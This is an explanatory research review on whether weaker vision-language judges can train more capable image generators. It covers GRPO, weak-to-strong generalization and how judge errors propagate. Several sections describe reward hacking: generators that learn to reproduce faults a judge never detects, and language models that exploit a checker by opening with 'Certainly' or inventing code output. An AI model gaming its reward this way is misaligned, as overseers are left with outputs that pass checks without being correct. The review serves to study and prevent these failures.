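# Whether weaker vision-language judges can supervise more capable image generators

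## What it means for a judge to be weaker than the generator

An image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures from a written prompt. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can report how many dogs a picture contains or whether a shop sign has the wording the prompt asked for. Over the past two years, developers have increasingly used VLMs to grade the output of image generators. A model in that role is a judge, and the number it gives an image is the reward. Other judges are reward models, which developers train on human ratings to output a single score, or object detectors, which check whether the requested things are in the picture.

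Model judges are attractive largely because they can grade more images than people can. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a training run in which the generator made 32 images for each of 48 prompts and did this 200 times, producing a little over 300,000 graded images, not counting those the developers discarded. But a generator may be able to draw things that its judge cannot reliably see, such as small lettering, the joints of a hand or individual faces in a large crowd. It is then unclear whether the generator can keep improving at those things beyond the judge's ability to assess them.

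### How a verdict reaches the generator

The simplest way to use a judge leaves the generator unchanged. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) defines best-of-N selection as drawing N images from the base model and keeping the one that a picker prefers. The finished system in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* does this with up to four candidates, using a VLM to compare them against the user's request and keep the strongest. A bad choice affects only one image and doesn't carry over to the next prompt.

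Developers can use preference pairs to train the generator on the judge's verdicts. The judge compares two images for the same prompt and marks one as better. Training, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO), then makes the preferred image more likely relative to the other. Developers can collect all the pairs beforehand, so the judge doesn't have to run during training.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually uses the judge throughout training to grade new images as the generator changes, but it can use the same verdicts as DPO. *TextAlign* (2026), a method for improving the lettering in generated images, calls a VLM three times to check the text as a whole, then word by word, then glyph by glyph. Each call returns yes-or-no indicators, which are combined into a score that can be used for either DPO or RL.

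A common form of RL for this purpose is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out its steps for language models, and they carry over to pictures. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the judge scores each of them. Training then computes an "advantage" for every image:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

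Each update makes the generator more likely to produce images with a positive advantage and less likely to produce images with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In *ReasonGen-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used this formula for image generation with a very simple judge, a 7-billion-parameter VLM that answered only whether the picture matched the prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for a chef holding a knife, and the judge scores four images, A to D, out of 10. The first row below gives invented scores, and the other rows show what happens when the judge is more generous, squeezes its scores together, or gives every image the same mark.

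| Scores for A, B, C, D | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 8, 9, 9, 10 | 9 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 6.9, 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 | 7 | 0.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The generator learns only from score differences within a group of images. A judge that scores every image two points too high therefore has the same effect on training as a stricter one, while a judge that gives every image a 7 provides no training signal. Scores squeezed into a narrow range are more worrying, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a spread of 0.2 points change the generator as much as a spread of 2, even if the smaller spread is only noise.

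Images B and C in the top row both got a 7 and have an advantage of zero. If the chef in B has five fingers on each hand and the chef in C has six on one hand, but the judge missed the extra finger, this update does not favour the correct hand over the wrong one.

Developers filter out flat groups because they are useless. Zhang and colleagues dropped every group in which all the images got the same yes-or-no verdict from the judge. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* keeps a group only if its scores for matching the prompt span at least 2 points out of 10, a rule that would keep the top two rows of the table and discard the bottom two. In Tencent's *WeLM-Image* (2026), the developers did trial runs before training and kept only the prompts whose rewards varied enough. These filters save computation, but they can't separate score differences that reflect the pictures from those caused by the judge's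 mistakes.

### Three senses of "weaker"

People who call a judge weaker than a generator may have quite different things in mind.

A judge may be called weaker because it has fewer parameters. Using a smaller judge can hurt the generator a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter judge with a 3-billion one from the same family, the generator's score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on GenEval, a 2023 test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. The same generator scored 0.57 without any reinforcement learning, so training with the small judge made it worse. But a smaller model of the same family usually has less visual skill too, and this comparison cannot show which difference caused the drop.

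*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's size from its ability more clearly. It tested whether models notice malformed characters in generated images, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops for both missed flaws and false alarms. On English text, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL scored 0.03, and the same model scored 0.86 after training on examples of broken lettering. GPT-5, presumably a far larger model, scored 0.17. Ranking the three judges by parameter count would therefore presumably put GPT-5 first, even though the trained 8-billion-parameter model detected flaws much better.

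It is more useful to define weakness by skill at a stated visual task. A judge is weaker than a generator at small lettering, for example, if it misses errors or merits in the lettering that the generator can produce. The same judge may be adequate for colours, so whether it is good enough for a given generator depends on the task. Developers have begun to treat these tasks separately. *WeLM-Image* trained four VLM judges, one each for agreement with the prompt, aesthetics, lettering and natural appearance, and added a detector for deformed structures because general-purpose VLMs were poor at recognising them.

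Finally, a judge may be weaker because it was trained on images from older generators, whose typical faults differ from those of newer ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a similar problem in *Trust Your Critic*. They trained their judge on images from five generators, ranging from the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the recent Z-Image-Turbo, so that it would not overfit to the artifacts of any one of them.

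An older evaluator can also reject correct images. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering generators during generation, includes an audit of 227 images that GenEval's original automatic evaluator had marked as wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct. That is a large share, though GPT-5.5 is itself a judge and may have been too lenient. The audit covered only rejected images, so it doesn't measure how often the old evaluator accepted wrong ones.

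### When checking is easier than drawing, and when it is harder

A weaker judge can still be useful to a generator, the usual argument goes, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. If a prompt asks for exactly 23 dice, the generator has to get the whole picture right, since a single extra die makes it wrong. The judge can check that picture one die at a time, marking each die as it counts.

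*GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of hard tests for image models, breaks up the checking in this way. For a counting question, the VLM draws a box around each object, checks whether the boxes fit, and tries again if they don't, up to a fixed number of attempts. An ordinary program counts the boxes. If the boxes never fit, the test drops the task instead of forcing a verdict. Of its 801 tasks, 557 need this kind of marked evidence. A generator has fewer chances to correct its mistakes, and *LogicVal* (2026), which tests generators on simple scenes with strict logical requirements, found that current ones still struggle with exact counts.

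Some evidence suggests that part of the difficulty is getting knowledge from one half of a model to the other. In *GIR-Bench* (2025), a test of models that both read and draw images, the models often had the knowledge a prompt called for but failed to use it when drawing. The paper's proposed explanation is that reasoning happens mostly in the language part, which in many designs passes only limited information to the drawing part.

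Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, came close to measuring whether checking an image is easier than drawing one, and by how much. They posed 646 questions that a model could answer either in words or with a picture. One kind of question shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 got 25% of these right in words and 10% right as pictures. On instructions for changing an image, the open model Bagel did better with pictures, getting 76% right, compared with 59% in words. GPT-5-mini marked the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200. Describing the right answer is not quite the same task as judging someone else's picture, but Bagel's result is evidence against any general rule that checking an image is easier than making one.

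How well a VLM judges also depends on how the request is worded. Zhao and colleagues noticed that VLMs often overlooked small changes when asked to grade an edited image, but could identify those changes when asked to describe how the image differed from the original. A model can therefore have the necessary skill and still judge poorly if the prompt doesn't elicit it.

A judge can be weaker than the generator when assessing lettering. Developers train text-reading models to recover words from damaged or half-hidden writing, which makes them poorly suited to judging whether letters are drawn correctly. Zhu and colleagues explain that such models rely on learned language patterns and correct errors in what they read. If one E in COFFEE is missing a stroke on a café sign, the model still returns "COFFEE", and a reward that compares this string with the prompt gives full marks. A flawless sign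 gets the same score. The generator can draw both signs, but the judge cannot tell them apart, so the pair adds no reward difference to the group.

Fine structure in general seems to cause the same problem. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used reward models for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt all fail to penalise structural artifacts. A generator can learn how skin or brickwork looks from millions of examples, but its judge's training may never have required it to learn which small irregularities are wrong.

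*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) named and tested the idea that models can produce what they fail to understand. For images, it used Midjourney as the generator and separate models, including OpenCLIP, to test understanding. OpenCLIP had to pick the image that matched a prompt from a set of candidates. It was right every time when the wrong candidates were obviously wrong, but only about 69% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. These models are long out of date, and the paradox is a comparison with humans, who can typically understand more than they can make. In absolute terms, the image models of 2023 were still better at selecting a correct image than at drawing one.

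*Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports a starker case, in which a frontier model drew famous film posters and separately described them in writing. The descriptions contained over seven times as many errors as the drawings. The model worked from memory, so this is weaker evidence about judges, which can see the images they assess. But it does show that even a single model can draw something well without being able to describe it equally well.

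### Two positions on what a weak judge does

One position is that a judge weaker than the generator at some skill limits how far the generator can improve at it. Zhao and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that under RL, image quality is "fundamentally bound by the accuracy and reliability of the critics", their word for judges. The argument is that in the group-relative step, the reward is the generator's only source of information about what counts as a good picture. If the judge gives right and wrong images the same score, the generator learns nothing about the difference, and if the judge prefers the wrong image, further training does harm. Zhao and colleagues say that general-purpose VLMs overlook objects, invent details and reason poorly about space, which produces noisy scores that misguide the training. Even leading generators still draw broken characters when they render text, and Zhu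 and colleagues similarly blame judges that cannot perceive the flaws.

The opposing position is that an imperfect judge slows learning but doesn't limit the final result. Rad and colleagues argued for this in January 2026 with a mathematical model of GRPO, under the slogan "rate, not fate". If the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, each update moves a little probability, on average, from wrong answers to correct ones. The trained model therefore ends up where a perfect judge would have taken it, only later, even if individual verdicts are unreliable. Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels comes to outperform the weaker model, gives this position some support from outside image generation.

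The argument has limits. Rad and colleagues ran their experiments on Python programming with artificial noise in the rewards, not on images. Their theory also requires the model to produce a correct answer at least occasionally, since RL can only amplify what already appears in its samples. They acknowledge that AI judges may add systematic bias as well as random noise.

Both sides would agree that a judge no better than chance at a skill cannot teach it. They disagree about a judge that is somewhat better than chance. Suppose a generator is trained indefinitely against a judge that is right about 80% of the time on small lettering. Read literally, the claim that the judge bounds the generator predicts that the lettering will level off below the quality a better judge could have taught. "Rate, not fate" predicts that it will keep improving, slowly, as long as the judge is more likely to approve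 correct images than wrong ones.

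## What weak-to-strong generalization has shown so far

The best-known evidence that a weak supervisor need not hold back a stronger model comes from language models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody could test that directly, so they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the system.

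### The 2023 experiment

For each task, Burns et al. (2023) fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labelled new examples, getting some wrong, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

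The result of each run is a single ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 85%, the student has closed 15 points of a 25-point gap, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means the student is worse than its supervisor. The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 84% and a ceiling of 85%, a student at 86% has a PGR of 2 and a student at 83% has a PGR of −1.

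Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as commonsense reasoning and sentiment analysis, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size.

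Students closed the least of the gap in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They usually closed about 10% of it and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging for supervising image generators, because a judge also compares two outputs and picks the better one.

Some changes to the training improved results, though not in every setting. One change added a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

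These models are now several generations old, and the 10% figure was specific to them and to OpenAI's private data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used public preference data to train 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The larger models often matched or came close to the ceiling, as long as the test data resembled the training data.

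### Why a student can beat its teacher

A model trained to reproduce flawed labels can end up more accurate than the labels. Burns and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. A large model has already learned many useful distinctions during pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which one the task calls for, and labels that are mostly right can do that.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how weak-to-strong generalization depends on pretraining. They took 154 snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points during pretraining, and trained each on preference labels from a model of about a billion parameters. The earliest snapshots, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform this supervisor. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off.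 Success also correlated with how easily a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the snapshot's internal activations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that theorists have found special cases in which a student can surpass its teacher without pretraining.

The other half of the explanation is that students are bad at copying mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones, even though the training pushed all of them to agree. Students seem more likely to copy an error when it is predictable. When the researchers made weak labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they built the supervisor from a subset of the student's own features, which made the supervisor's mistakes easy to reproduce, the student barely improved on it.

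Another experiment made imitation trivial by including the weak supervisor's answer in every question, so the student could match the supervisor's labels by copying them. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this failure to imitate into an inequality:

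student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Each error is the average squared difference from the correct scores. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's scores after training. If a teacher that grades images out of 10 has an error of 4 and the misfit is 1.5, the student's error is at most 2.5.

The proof is geometric. Think of each complete set of scores as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their scores. The sets of scores that the student can produce form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. The correct scores lie inside it, while the teacher's scores may lie outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the teacher. From there, the lines to the teacher and to the correct scores meet at a right angle or a wider one. Pythagoras' theorem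 then gives:

teacher's error ≥ misfit + student's error

Moving the misfit to the other side gives the bound. The convexity assumption holds when developers train only the last linear layer of a network, which is common but far from universal. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result from numerical scores to classification, using a different measure of disagreement.

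The inequality guarantees a gain from disagreement only when the student has moved as close to its teacher as it can, so that the remaining disagreement consists of teacher errors the student couldn't express. A student flexible enough to reproduce all of the teacher's scores has zero misfit and no guaranteed gain.

Longer training can therefore do harm. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then start to fall before the student had finished one pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding the peak required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against excessive training.

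In Yao and colleagues' mathematical model, too, the student's error falls at first and then settles at a level that more training doesn't reduce. That level depends partly on the teacher's systematic bias, and this part of their bound grows with the square of the bias. They had to simplify pretraining heavily to prove this, but the result is a reason to doubt that "rate, not fate" holds for a judge whose mistakes are systematic.

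### Results with images

Several groups have run the same kind of experiment on image classification. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, label 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. They then trained a simple classifier on those labels, using features from DINO, a family of vision models pretrained on images without labels. The student models' success therefore can't be due to having learned the task in pretraining.

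Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, used a stronger teacher, a ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Their student, a vision transformer also pretrained without labels, reached 82.5% after training on the teacher's predictions alone. They also claim in the abstract that their method beats fine-tuning on the full set of true labels. In the runs behind that claim, the student got the true labels as well as the teacher's predictions, so the result is little evidence about weak supervision on its own.

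*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It used DomainNet, a dataset that covers the same 345 object categories in six visual styles, from photographs to quick doodles. For each style, a smaller vision model learned from correct labels and then labelled new images for CLIP.

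The table gives accuracies in percent and the PGR calculated from them. The rows for Li and colleagues give results on infographics, the style on which their teacher was weakest.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| Burns and colleagues, DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |
| Guo and colleagues, ViT-B | 80.4 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 0.68 |
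| Li and colleagues, plain label copying | 31.7 | 30.6 | 50.8 | −0.06 |
| Li and colleagues, class prototypes | 31.7 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 0.75 |

When the student was a linear classifier on top of CLIP trained simply to copy its teacher's labels, it did worse than the teacher in five of the six styles. With Li and colleagues' method, the student beat the teacher in all six. The method represents each category by a prototype that starts as CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and the weak labels only adjust it. This fits the pretraining explanation well, since the student starts from what CLIP already associates with the word and needs to learn less about the category from bad labels.

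These results all concern classification, where the student picks from a fixed list of categories. There is much less evidence for image generators. *SELMA* (2024) fine-tuned the generator SDXL on images made by an older and weaker one, Stable Diffusion 2. SDXL became better at following prompts, and its images scored higher on automatic measures of human preference. The gains were comparable to those from training SDXL on its own images. So a generator can learn from a weaker generator's images, but SDXL was learning to copy finished images, and no judge scored its attempts.

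### When the images change

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. This is often not true of an image judge, which may have learned from older generators' pictures and must label output that keeps changing as the generator trains.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label corrupted versions of such photographs. A stronger student trained on those labels performed worse than its weak teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. Their remedy trains the student on labels from several weak models at once and learns how much weight to give each model. The best weak model usually received the largest weight, even though the student's training used no correct labels.

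Le and colleagues looked for the same problem in reward models. They trained students on one set of human preferences and tested them on others of the same broad type, such as different collections of judgments about harmful answers. In one case, the student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on familiar data and by 0.52 on another dataset. In another, the PGR on familiar data was 1,537%, which can only happen when the teacher is already almost at the ceiling, but the student scored 0.39 points below its teacher on another dataset. These differences are small, but they show that a good result on familiar data is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar data.

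Their explanation is that fine-tuning on weak labels shifts the student's internal features towards quirks of one dataset. Penalising large changes to those features usually helped. For example, when the student was trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, the penalty increased its lead over its teacher on a different helpfulness dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. However, one student trained this way still finished 2.61 points below its teacher on unfamiliar data.

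### Copying labels and optimising a score

In the classification experiments, researchers chose the examples, the supervisor labelled them once, and training pushed the student to reproduce those labels. A mislabelled picture does limited damage there, because the student can't add more pictures like it to the training set. A generator trained with RL produces its own training examples. If the judge overrates some kind of image, the generator makes more images of that kind, and they become a larger share of what the judge scores next.

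Suppose a generator draws 100 shop signs and 60 are correct. The judge accepts 54 of the correct signs and rejects 38 of the 40 wrong ones, so it is right 92% of the time. The two wrong signs it accepts both have a letter with a missing stroke, a fault this judge never detects. A student trained to copy the verdicts would get only two labels with this error among 100 and might well not learn to repeat it. A generator trained to pass the judge, however, would get the highest reward by always drawing the fault, because signs with the missing stroke pass every time and correct signs pass only 90% of the time.

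Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the student reward models predicted preferences, but did not study whether those models would remain accurate when another model was trained to maximize their scores.

One advantage of optimising a score over copying a teacher is that the student isn't aiming at the teacher's own performance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that copying a small language model after RL passes on the small model's limitations along with what it learned. Its method instead transfers only the changes that RL made to the small model's behaviour, which raised a larger model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 48.3% to 58.3%. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that a student optimising a verifier's reward is limited by the verifier and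 by what the student can produce, not by a weak teacher's capacity.

These results are only partly encouraging for image generators. In both papers the teacher is weak but the reward is reliable, because a program can check a mathematical answer. With a VLM judge, the reward comes from the weak model, so the judge's failure to see errors matters a great deal, even though its inability to draw no longer does.

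*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is closer to the image case because it ran RL on flawed rewards. Llama models reached a perfect training reward sooner than Qwen models but did worse on new problems. They had memorised answers, and their written reasoning didn't support those answers. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning before RL fixed this, but fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not. As in the pretraining results, much of the outcome depended on what the model had learned before the weak supervision began.

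A weak model can also help by giving comments instead of labels or scores. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small language model comment on a larger one's answers, which the larger model then revised. On a test of following instructions, this raised the share of correct first answers from 61.6% to 72.1%. The comparison was with the larger model's unrevised answers, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. On a set of hard science questions, reusing the most misleading comments cut the success rate over four attempts from 74.8% to 68.2%. Jin and colleagues tested only text, but an image judge could work in a similar way, for example by reporting that a sign is missing a letter, provided the generator can act on the comment.

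Some of the weak-to-strong findings should carry over to generators trained with RL. Pretraining still matters, because if a generator already draws a correct hand occasionally, the judge only has to prefer it. The kind of error also matters, probably more than it does in copying, because RL amplifies any predictable mistake that earns a high score. Training on preference pairs collected in advance falls between copying and RL, because the generator can still learn the judge's mistakes but can't produce new images to exploit them while the pairs stay fixed.

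The results apply most directly when developers train a stronger VLM to copy a weak judge's labels, then use it as the next judge. The new judge may well beat the old one on familiar images, but the evidence on distribution shift is a good reason to check it on the newest generator's output before relying on it.

The misfit bound does not apply to image generators, because it assumes a student that gives the same kind of answer as its teacher and moves as close to those answers as it can, whereas a generator makes images and training moves it towards high scores. PGR cannot be used unchanged either, because its floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and a judge that makes no images has none. The generator's score before training can serve as the floor, and its score after training with a much better judge as the ceiling. In Zhang and colleagues' GenEval comparison, the generator scored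 0.57 before training, 0.45 after training with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 0.86 with a 7-billion one. If the larger judge sets the ceiling, the smaller one's PGR is (0.45 − 0.57) / (0.86 − 0.57), or about −0.41.

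## How a judge's errors pass into the generator

The "rate, not fate" argument depends on a single measure of the judge. Youden's index, written J, compares how often the judge accepts correct images with how often it accepts wrong ones:

J = true pass rate − false pass rate

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts 90% of correct images and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. A judge that accepts 60% of both has a J of 0, and its verdicts carry no information about which images are correct. A negative J means the judge accepts wrong images more often than correct ones.

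### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Take one prompt, and let p be the share of the generator's images that are wrong. Rad and colleagues use p in this sense, so p falls as the generator learns. The judge gives each image a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which makes the mean reward

true pass rate − J × p

The average reward for a correct image is the true pass rate, which is J × p above the mean, and for a wrong image it is the false pass rate, which is J × (1 − p) below the mean. GRPO divides both differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of a correct image exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. When J is positive, training moves probability from wrong images to correct ones. When J is 0, training changes the generator in no consistent direction, and when J is negative, training makes it worse.

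The expected change in p at each step is

−η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. The last factor is small when the generator is almost always right or almost always wrong. Even with a perfect judge, a prompt that the generator gets right one time in ten improves at about a fifth of the speed of one it gets right half the time. As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues say that a judge with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. (One of their equations prints this ratio upside down, but the derivation is clear.)

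They tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on 10,239 Python problems, randomly flipping correct verdicts to set the pass rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs after two passes through the data.

| J | True pass rate | False pass rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
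| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. But the runs ended after 1,410 steps, when those with noisy judges were still behind the one with a perfect judge. The experiment therefore supports the claim about how fast the generator learns, but the claim about where it ends up still rests on the mathematics.

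The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J doesn't fully determine how fast the generator learns. When correct answers are rare, a judge that never accepts wrong ones gives few rewards, so σ is small and J/σ is large. Under the formula, a generator with a 13% success rate learns about 2.3 times as fast from the stricter judge as from the lenient one. For a skill that the generator rarely gets right, false passes are probably more harmful than false rejections.

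Most other experiments with random errors agree, but not all do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards in language-model training. In one, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicted slow learning at worst.

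### A penalty for leaving the starting model

RL often includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, but Rad and colleagues ran these experiments without one. The distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. According to the researchers' theory, with any such penalty and a positive J, p settles somewhere between 0 and its starting value. Where it settles depends on J, so with a penalty, even random errors affect the final result.

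A formula derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The best possible model under this kind of objective gives each output a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If the judge's errors are random, a correct image earns J more reward on average than a wrong one, so the odds of a correct image grow by a factor of exp(J/β). Suppose a generator starts out right 30% of the time and β is 0.5. Training can raise this to at most 76% with a perfect judge and 54% with a judge whose J is 0.5, however long it lasts.

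The penalty can be much weaker in practice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) trains image models with β set to 0.01 for generation and 0.02 for editing. With β at 0.01 and J at 0.5, the formula would multiply the odds by e⁵⁰, and the ceiling would be too close to 100% to matter. This is only a rough guide because the formula leaves out GRPO's division by σ, but it suggests that the training budget will often limit the generator more than the penalty does.

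### Errors that the generator can repeat

All of this assumes the judge's errors are random, meaning every wrong image has the same chance of passing. If the errors are systematic, the judge passes the same kind of wrong image every time, and the generator can learn to produce that kind.

In another invented version of the shop-sign example, the generator gets 30% of the signs right. Another 60% are wrong, and the judge rejects them all. The last 10% are wrong in a way the judge never detects, so they always pass. The judge therefore classifies 90% of the signs correctly. It accepts every correct sign and 10 of every 70 wrong ones, a false pass rate of 14.3%, so J is about 0.86.

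The developer then retrains the generator on only the signs that passed. Of every 40 that passed, 30 are correct, so a generator that reproduces this mix is right 75% of the time. In the next round, all its wrong signs have the fault the judge misses, so every sign passes and the generator stays at 75% in later rounds.

Suppose instead that the judge passes each wrong sign at random, with the same 14.3% probability. The first round again gives 75% correct signs, but the judge still rejects six in seven of the remaining wrong ones. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct sign by seven, so the second round gives 95.5% and the third 99.3%.

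Random error therefore slows the generator's improvement, while systematic error limits how accurate it can become. That limit is the share of correct images among all those that pass, which differs from the judge's accuracy because it also depends on what the generator originally drew. The next table varies the example, keeping the undetected fault at 10% of the signs.

| Correct | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, always passed | Judge's accuracy | J | Ceiling |
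|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 10% | 90% | 0.89 | 33% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 90% | 0.86 | 75% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% | 0.75 | 86% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, and J is highest where the ceiling is lowest. To estimate the ceiling, a developer would have to check how many of the images that pass are wrong and whether the wrong ones share a fault.

RL with a KL penalty has the same ceiling. In the formula above, images with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, so correct signs and undetected faults stay at three to one. Without a penalty, the outcome could be worse. Rad and colleagues prove that the correct kind of answer that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the other correct kinds. A fault that always passes earns the same reward as a correct sign, so the same result should apply to it. If the correct signs came in four styles, each making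 up 7% or 8% of the output, and the faulty signs came in a single style at 10%, the faulty style would crowd out the others and accuracy would fall to zero. Real generators share weights between styles, so the result is unlikely to be this clear-cut.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors directly. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker also accepted answers that were close to correct, its false pass rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, and learning stalled. Halving the accepted range, so that it covered only answers on one side of the correct one, made the results worse, even though the checker made fewer errors at the start. The image equivalent might be a judge that notices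 missing objects but overlooks extra ones, which would push the generator towards drawing too many.

In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but "python" led it to write code and invent the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether it tended to occur with correct answers. Rare habits that occurred with wrong answers disappeared.

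Systematic false rejections did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy still improved, though later. A generator could probably adapt to an image judge in a similar way, by avoiding styles that the judge wrongly rejects. It would lose some variety, but not necessarily accuracy. But the generator can't learn to handle a kind of prompt if the judge rejects every correct image for it.

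There is a little evidence from images as well. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small generator on 500 handwritten digits. They then had it generate new digits, filtered these with a verifier and retrained it on the ones that passed, repeating the process 40 times. The digits became clearer, whereas without the filter they deteriorated badly. Their theory, worked out for linear regression, leads to the same conclusion as the sign example, that the verifier's bias determines where repeated retraining ends up and its strictness affects only how fast it gets there.

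Naturally occurring errors can do less harm than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The share of false passes did not grow in any of its three families of runs, and in one it shrank. On average, the tests still separated right programs from wrong ones, and the models apparently never learned to exploit the gaps. A systematic error is therefore a risk to check for, but it limits the generator only if the generator produces that kind of faulty output often enough for training to reinforce it.

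### Choosing the best of several images

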